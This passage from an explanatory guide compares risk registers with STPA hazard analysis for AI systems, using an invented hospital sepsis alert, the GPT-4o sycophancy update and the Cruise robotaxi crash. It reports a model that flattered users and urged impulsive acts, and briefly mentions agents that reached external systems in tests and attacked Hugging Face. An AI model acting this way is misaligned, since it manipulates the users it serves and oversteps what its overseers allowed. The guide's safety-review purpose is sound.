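The interval accounts only for chance variation, not for differences between the planted hazards and the real ones. The planted hazards may well be easier to find, because people plant what they can think of. An engineer who deletes ten lines of feedback, for example, tests only whether the team notices missing feedback. The retraining problem would be hard to plant unless somebody at the hospital already understood it, and then the team could learn about it by asking that person.

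### Replaying real incidents

An incident gives the team a hazard that certainly existed and that nobody had to invent. To replay one, the team takes an analysis as it stood before the incident and asks whether it would have led a reader to this hazard. It then asks whether the analysis would have led to the control that was missing. Each question gets its own score:

hazard score = incidents whose hazard the analysis named ÷ incidents replayed

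control score = incidents whose missing control the analysis identified ÷ incidents replayed

The hazard score and the control score can be far apart. Suppose the hospital replays five incidents from other hospitals with similar alerts. In four of them, a patient with sepsis was treated too late because of a silenced alert, a bed swap, a bad threshold or a retrained model. The register's row on missed cases covers the hazard in all four, so the hazard score is 80 per cent. The response listed in that row is to keep up routine nursing checks and review missed cases monthly. If more nursing checks would have helped in only one case, the control score is 20 per cent.

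*Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies*, a study of Indonesian oil and gas facilities, also treats safeguards as a separate and often overlooked measure of quality. The separate measure is useful because an organisation can identify a hazard and then do nothing for years to prevent it.

The choice of incidents affects both scores. The hospital's own incidents are the ones that its analysis failed to prevent, so incidents from other organisations give a fairer score. AI developers now have more incidents to use, including the 2026 cases in which laboratories' agents reached external systems during misconfigured tests.

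### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's review process in enough detail to replay it roughly.

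OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and reinforcing the high-scoring ones. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed the model's memory and how fresh its data was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI already knew about the hazard. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. A register with a row for "sycophancy" would have done no better than those discussions, so the answer to the question about the hazard is yes.

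OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy, and the company hadn't asked its expert testers to look for it. Some of the testers still said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against good results from its other tests and from a trial with a small number of users, and released the update.

The user trial was a poor check on this hazard because it measured approval through ratings, preferences and usage, and the training had just given more weight to similar ratings. A model that had learned to please people would probably do well in the trial. In STPA terms, the company's release decision depended on feedback with the same bias as the training, so two sources of evidence that seemed separate could fail together.

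A team using STPA might have found this by asking what OpenAI needed to know before releasing an update and where that information came from, but it would also have had to ask what happens when the sources disagree. Adding a sycophancy test might not have been enough, because OpenAI already had tests for hallucination and deception and used them mainly to track progress rather than to block releases. The missing control was a test or a human judgement that could stop the launch. OpenAI later committed to both, and said it would block launches over a model's behaviour even when the user trials looked good.

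A rule that lets testers block a release looks obviously right now only because the testers were right this time. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the previous year, and OpenAI's account doesn't include how often testers had felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine. If testers had doubts about every update, the rule would have stopped all of them.

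### The Cruise robotaxi

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, struck her at 18.6 miles per hour and stopped on top of her. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

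Exponent, an engineering consultancy, investigated the crash for Cruise, which released the findings in a filing to a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). Exponent found no failed hardware and no software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Just before the impact, the laser sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which stuck out to one side, so the software placed her beside the car. It was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so it drove on.

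Outsiders can't fully replay this incident, because Cruise's earlier hazard analysis is not public. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that both investigation reports left the company's safety engineering out of their scope. But according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software pulled over after many collisions and stayed still after others, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The designers had evidently considered that moving after a collision could be dangerous, but it is unknown whether they had thought of a person trapped underneath.

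In an STPA, pulling over after a collision would be a control action, and "the car pulls over while a person is underneath it" is a natural answer to the question of when giving that command would be unsafe. Finding the control that would prevent this is harder, because there are at least two candidates. Cruise changed the collision detection software and reported that a car with the update would have stayed still on 2 October. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests instead that, after hitting a pedestrian, the car should have waited for confirmation from remote staff before moving.

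Waiting is the more robust of the two controls, because it would work whatever had caused the software's error. It was also practical, since remote staff were connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened. By then, however, the car was already moving. An analysis that recommended only better detection would have dealt with the cause of this crash but left the car free to move after the next error. A replay should therefore record which control the analysis identified.

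The argument for waiting was weaker before the crash. Robotaxis that stopped in the road had blocked traffic and emergency vehicles, and Koopman suggests that criticism of this may have influenced the design. An analyst in 2022 would have had to weigh a common and embarrassing problem against a rare one that nobody had seen. Staff discussing the crash afterwards still called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to keep track of a pedestrian through such an impact.

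A register could also have listed the hazard but scored it too low to get attention. After the crash, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover 50 million miles a year. At Cruise's estimated rate, that fleet could have anywhere from one such collision every two years to five a year, even though the risk for one car sounds negligible.

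### Guarding against hindsight

Anyone who knows how an incident ended will find hints of it in the analysis. A reader who has heard about the Cruise crash will see "The car moves when it should not" as a prediction of it, although without that knowledge the statement looks like a truism. This problem is worse in long analyses. One with hundreds of recommendations may well contain the right one, but nobody could have picked it out before the incident, and the organisation might never have reached it.

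The team should write down the missing control before opening the analysis, so that nobody can choose one to match what the analysis contains. It should then use a dated copy of the analysis and require anyone who claims a match to point to the exact row or cell. If the control appears in a long list, the team should also check whether anyone had given it an owner or a deadline.

The hospital can measure the remaining bias by mixing real incidents with plausible invented ones. Judges who don't know which are which then decide whether the register anticipated each incident. If they decide that it anticipated 8 of 10 real incidents and also 8 of 10 invented ones, its rows are probably so broad that they would match almost anything.

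## How to review the safety analysis of an AI system

A reviewer has to accept or reject another team's analysis, usually in much less time than the team spent on it. In *Hazard Analysis*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Rebstock (2022) points out that a reviewer can show that a statement is wrong but can hardly prove that nothing is missing. He found plenty of published guidance on writing hazard analyses but very little on judging them.

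The main exception was NRC's own *Draft Research Information Letter 1101* (2014), which sets out criteria for judging the hazard analysis of a reactor's digital safety system. It doesn't cover AI, but many of its criteria apply well to AI systems because they concern the analysts, the system's dependencies and later changes. Suppose the invented hospital's board asks a safety manager from another hospital to review the sepsis register and the STPA together. She could work through these eight steps.

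### 1. Check the scope and the losses

The reviewer asks for the system's boundary, the list of losses and who agreed on it, and what the team left out and who handles that instead. An excluded item that nobody else handles is a warning sign. A boundary drawn around the software alone is another, because it leaves out everyone who acts on the software's output.

The hospital's STPA excludes leaks of patient data because other staff handle them. The reviewer can confirm this quickly, since the data protection officer owns the register's row on privacy breaches. Comparing the two scopes also shows that the register omits harm from unnecessary antibiotics and that the STPA does not list worse care for some groups of patients as a loss.

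NRC also asks whether the analysts covered every mode of operation and the transitions between modes. For the sepsis alert, the register covers an outage but not the transition in the hour after it, when the program restarts and might issue a backlog of alerts all at once.

### 2. Ask how the team found every row

For each row of the risk register, the reviewer asks where the risk came from and who helped identify it. It's a bad sign if every row came from one meeting, or if "expert judgement" is the only source listed.

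The sepsis register draws on a fairly good range of sources. Three rows came from the workshop, three from published lists, two from the incident log and two from interviews. But the team interviewed the head of security and the procurement manager, and did not interview a night nurse, who knows most about silenced alerts, or the vendor's engineer, who knows most about retraining. For the STPA, the reviewer asks who wrote the answer in each cell. If a language model drafted any of the answers, she also needs the model's log.

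Rebstock considers the analysts' training, skill and commitment most important, but competence is hard to judge. Thomas (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, reports that NRC had no criteria for deciding who was competent to perform or verify an STPA. Thomas helped develop STPA and the study is favourable to it, which makes this gap more believable. Without such criteria, a reviewer can ask the lead analyst for an earlier analysis and for one finding in it that changed a design.

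The reviewer should also ask whether any objection changed the analysis. If nobody can recall one, people may have kept their doubts to themselves. NRC's draft warns of organisations that pack review groups with people who will agree, or label a dissenter "not a team player".

### 3. Compare the control structure with how the system really runs

In 2023, NRC staff tried STPA on a digital reactor protection system, using documents based mainly on a withdrawn reactor design. Gutierrez, Cook and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learned in Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to a Nuclear Facility* that the documents were voluminous but did not explain the operators' actions well enough for the team to model them accurately. In one cell, an analyst wrote that there was "presumably" a point at which the operator paused for checks, and added that the team had not yet found those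 checks in the documents. The entry is honest about this gap, but a finished analysis would hide it if someone deleted "presumably" without finding the answer.

The reviewer therefore needs evidence from outside the documents the team used. She can ask for the list of people with access to the software's settings and the log of who changed them. She can also spend a few hours on the ward, preferably at night.

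Suppose the log shows that an on-call IT engineer, who isn't in the hospital's control structure, paused the alert twice last winter because a ward asked him to. The team had treated switching off the alert as part of setting the threshold, which assumed that only the committee could do it. The engineer's pause is a new control action, so the team has four more questions to answer, including what happens if the pause lasts longer than intended.

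### 4. Analyse a few control actions afresh

The reviewer chooses two or three control actions, answers STPA's questions about them before reading the team's answers, and then compares the two sets of answers. She should choose the actions herself, because the team would offer the ones it had analyzed best.

She shouldn't choose the two control actions at random, either. If the team was careless about one of its six actions, a random pair would include that action only a third of the time. She would do better to pick actions that affect many patients and those for which the team wrote "does not apply".

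The vendor's deployment of a retrained model meets both conditions. NRC's draft has more prompts than STPA's four questions, including whether a command interferes with another action. That prompt might lead the reviewer to ask what happens to silenced alerts when the vendor installs a new model. Suppose the installation turns these alerts back on. Forty alerts for patients already on treatment then sound at once, and nurses miss the alert for a new patient. The team could have listed this hazard under STPA's "given when unsafe", but nobody thought of it.

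A single missed finding is no reason to reject an analysis, because two competent teams will always differ a little. Several missed findings of the same type are more serious. If most of them concern the moment when one setting replaces another, the team should recheck the whole table for problems at these changeovers.

Two people should do this step together if possible. Gutierrez and colleagues found that group work was more effective than individual work, and that short, intensive sessions built reviewing skills better than weekly meetings over five months.

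### 5. Trace from losses to safeguards and back

The reviewer picks a loss and traces it through the hazard, the unsafe control action and the loss scenario to a safeguard. She then asks for proof that the safeguard exists, such as a test result or a staff rota. The chain may end before it reaches a safeguard. For example, the hospital's second loss, harm from unnecessary antibiotics, leads to a physician ordering them for a patient with no bacterial infection, and neither document has a safeguard against that.

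Then she starts from a safeguard and works upwards. The register lists annual retraining as the response to falling accuracy, but according to the STPA, retraining can also stop the alerts for some septic patients. She might not have noticed that this safeguard can cause harm if she had read only one of the documents.

Tracing also catches clerical errors. One of the NRC trial's slides lists "loss of power generation" as the first loss. A hazard on the same slide, that the plant can't generate enough power, is linked to the third and fourth losses but not to the first. Somebody probably renumbered a longer list to fit the slide, and the mistake did no harm. In a licence application, the same mistake could lead a reviewer to check the wrong safeguards.

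The type of safeguard matters too. NRC's draft ranks preventing or eliminating a hazard first, then containing it, then monitoring for it and responding. The register's response to missed cases is to continue nursing checks and hold a monthly review, which both rank last. The reviewer should ask why no higher-ranked safeguard was practical.

### 6. Look for feedback nobody receives and safeguards nobody may use

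NRC's draft breaks safeguards that work by detecting trouble into six steps: monitoring, detecting, intervening, notifying someone independent, having that person act, and confirming that the system is safe again. A team can easily describe the monitoring in detail and forget the last two steps.

The reviewer asks for the latest copy of each report, the name of the person who read it and a decision that followed. She also asks who held each emergency power at 3 a.m. last Sunday. A good answer names a person in both cases, rather than a shared mailbox that received the report or a committee that held the power.

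The hospital does badly on both questions, because the committee never sees the review of missed cases and nobody else may raise the threshold out of hours. In practice the engineer fills that gap by pausing the alert, but nobody authorised him to do this or told the nurses to check patients more often while the alert was off. The final confirmation is also missing, because the head of IT restores the data feed after an outage but nobody is assigned to examine the patients whose scores the program skipped.

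The reviewer can test an emergency power cheaply by asking the night manager to explain, step by step, how she would stop the alert.

### 7. Check which changes reopen the analysis

A safety analysis applies to one version of a system, with particular tools and users. The reviewer asks which changes would reopen the analysis, and who would hear about each change first. If the analysis is reopened only on scheduled dates, it may be out of date for months before anyone looks at it.

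| Change | What the hospital's team would redo | Who would hear first |
|---|---|---|
| New model: the vendor retrains it | The scenarios for deployment and for the threshold, with a test on records from before the alert | Vendor's engineer |
| New tool: the program can order blood tests itself | The control structure, with four questions about the new control action | Clinical systems manager |
| New users: the alert starts on the maternity ward | The scope, the losses, and the model's accuracy for these patients | Ward manager |

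None of the people in the last column owns the analysis, so the hospital has to specify how the news will reach whoever does.

Even an improvement to the system is a reason to reopen the safety analysis. NEI (2021), the US nuclear industry's trade association, notes that digital controls can make a plant safer and more reliable but can also introduce new hazards. New safeguards need the same scrutiny. In its draft, NRC asks whether each safeguard has created a hazard of its own, and calls for analysts to repeat the analysis until they find no new hazards. That is a weak stopping rule, because a tired team can miss hazards that remain. The reviewer should ask whether someone fresh made the last pass.

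### 8. Write a verdict that states its limits

A useful verdict gives the version of the system, what the reviewer checked, what she left unchecked, the conditions, and the date or event that ends her approval. For the sepsis alert, she might write:

> I accept the analysis for the current model on the current wards, until the vendor retrains the model. I re-analysed two of the six control actions and found one more way for nurses to miss a patient. I did not re-analyse the other four or test the model. Before the next retraining, the medical director must send the review of missed cases to the committee, the hospital must give someone on every shift the authority to pause the alert, and the vendor must test the new model on records from before the alert. Within a month, the hospital must propose a safeguard against unnecessary antibiotics.

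If the hospital had submitted only the register, the reviewer should have rejected it, because it omits unnecessary antibiotics and its test for faulty updates could miss the retraining problem. She should also reject any analysis if the team that wrote it refuses to show her the logs, because she can then compare the control structure only with the documents the team used to draw it.

### Using both methods together

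The conditions in that verdict need owners and deadlines, and a register is a good place to keep them. In general, the hospital can use STPA to find hazards that arise from commands and feedback, and the register to assign the work, set priorities and record outside risks. Each row in the register should point to the scenarios behind it, as in these three:

| Row | Scenario behind it | Priority | Owner | Reopen when |
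|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining stops alerts for some septic patients | The records count patients whom early treatment saved as never having had sepsis | High: deaths are possible and an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the cause | Medical director | The vendor retrains the model or changes how it identifies sepsis |
| Nobody on duty may pause the alert | An epidemic causes a flood of false alarms while the committee is away | High: likely in any bad winter | Director of nursing | The committee's powers or the wards change |
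| Vendor insolvency | None, because it is an outside event; it could lead to "no new model" | Low: about once in 10 to 100 years | Procurement manager | The vendor's finances or ownership change |

The hospital can group its 88 possible scenarios by safeguard instead of giving each one a row, because one person can own and pay for a safeguard. For example, giving someone on each shift the authority to pause the alert addresses several scenarios, so they can share a row. Pointers from each row to its scenarios preserve the detail.

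The STPA team should, in turn, use findings from the risk register. If interviews for the register show that the vendor is short of money, the team can ask what the hospital would do if no new model came.

Other industries already combine methods. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a set of slides by Mutuel from a US Army safety office, places STPA's steps alongside the office's existing eight-element process. The elements include identifying hazards, assessing the risk, verifying that it has fallen, accepting what remains and managing it for the life of the system. STPA helps most with the early elements. Somebody with authority still has to accept the remaining risk, and a register can record who did so. Mutuel expects system-theoretic analyses to help with AI but calls them "not a complete solution". In the nuclear industry,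 Rebstock describes HAZCADS, an Electric Power Research Institute method that combines STPA with fault tree analysis.

### When a register alone is enough

A register is enough when the risks are familiar, a single person or team can deal with each one, and mistakes are easy to notice and reverse. Suppose the hospital buys a program that drafts job advertisements, and a manager edits every draft before publishing it. The program might produce biased wording or leak a salary, and the vendor might raise its price. Staff would probably find all of these risks with an afternoon's workshop and a published list of risks, and a full STPA would waste their time.

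The case for STPA becomes strong when mistakes can cause serious harm and any of the following is true:

- The software acts by itself, or people act on its output too quickly to check it.
- Several people or programs control the same thing, as the committee, the nurses and the vendor do with the sepsis alert.
- Somebody outside the organisation can change the system.
- The system's own output affects the data that people later use to judge or retrain it.

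The sepsis alert meets all four conditions. The job advertisement program would meet the first if the hospital let it publish without an editor, though a bad advertisement is much easier to correct than a missed dose of antibiotics.

For systems between these cases, the team can spend an hour drawing the control structure before deciding. If each controller gets the information it needs and no two controllers can undo each other's work, a register is probably enough. If the team disagrees about who may switch something off, it has a reason to continue with the control-structure analysis.

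### What the EU's rules require

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It must also evaluate the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and any others it finds in data collected after the system is on sale. Where possible, it must reduce risks through design before relying on warnings and training.

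The Act doesn't prescribe a method for finding risks. A provider could try to comply with a register it filled at one workshop, and a regulator who thought this inadequate would have to argue that the missing risks were foreseeable. Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by giving users adequate technical information. The sepsis vendor could supply a report on missed cases but couldn't make the hospital's committee read it. An analysis that satisfies Article 9 might therefore omit how a particular hospital runs the alert.

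These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) applies to a different group, the developers of general-purpose models. It is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter is for the most capable models, those that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. A developer that signs this chapter must always assess four named risks:

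- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The code also requires the developer to list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using what it knows about the model, similar models and past incidents. The developer then analyses these risks, decides which are systemic, and develops scenarios for those.

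The code requires the developer to search for risks beyond the four it names, which goes further than a fixed checklist. But it lets the developer decide how to compile the list of risks, the step where a register is weakest. Scenarios are written after the list is compiled, so a risk missing from the list won't have one. The developer could use STPA to compile the list, but the code doesn't require it.

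### How the US nuclear regulator judges a hazard analysis

NRC gives more detail on how to judge an analysis than either EU text. Its guidance, *Research Information Letter 1101* (final version 2015), focuses on evaluating a hazard analysis, not performing one. It provides a technical basis for reviewers' judgement, and NRC's licensing staff can turn its criteria into review standards for a particular reactor design. In 2022, Rebstock considered it an adequate starting point but said reviewers should also consider what people had learned since its publication.

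NRC has been much slower to decide how far it can rely on STPA. Its staff told Thomas that they lacked guidance for the difficult case where a safety system has no diverse backup and the applicant's safety claim rests largely on an STPA having found every significant hazard. A diverse backup uses a different kind of equipment, so that one flaw cannot disable both systems. NRC's *Digital Instrumentation and Controls Research* page, last updated in May 2026, describes continuing work on whether, and within what limits, STPA evidence could replace traditional measures such as diversity.

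If the analysts have missed something, a safety claim based on their analysis alone fails, but a backup of a different design may still work. For example, a hospital can keep up its routine nursing checks however good its analysis of the sepsis alert becomes.

### How AI companies identify hazards

The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks, which name dangerous capabilities and the precautions the company will take if a model reaches them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examines how these frameworks identify hazards. The versions it cites, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, date from 2024 and early 2025. Mylius found that the frameworks mention workshops, exercises with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but describe no systematic method.

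The companies may have used such a method without publishing it, but an outsider could not check how a company arrived at its list of dangers or which dangers it considered and dropped.

Mylius argues that a company must search systematically to be highly confident that it has found every significant risk. That seems right, though a systematic search doesn't guarantee such confidence. His argument about traceability is stronger. When a model or its safeguards change, a company that has linked each safeguard to a hazard can see which parts of its safety case to review. If it had only workshop notes, it would have to rely on people's memories.

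He suggests that a company without a structured method try STPA, though he does not claim it is the only method that would work. One or two people would apply it to a single threat and compare the results with the company's existing list of risks. The company would also record the hours, so that it could weigh the time spent against any new findings. As evidence that a small trial can be useful, he cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. According to the pilot's report, an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. One of the method's developers and a Google engineer made that estimate with hindsight.

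Mylius's finding also concerns earlier versions of the companies' safety frameworks and may not hold for newer ones. Anthropic introduced a comprehensive rewrite of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, and Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. But a rewrite doesn't show that a company has adopted a systematic method.

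In a current framework, a reader can look for a named method for finding hazards, the people who apply it, and at least one hazard it found that was not already on the company's list. Detailed thresholds for biological weapons or cyberattacks can't replace these, because they show how the company measures dangers it already knows about. Developers that follow the EU code must tell the EU's AI Office in a report how they identify other risks. A customer who can't see that report can ask the company for the same description before signing a contract.
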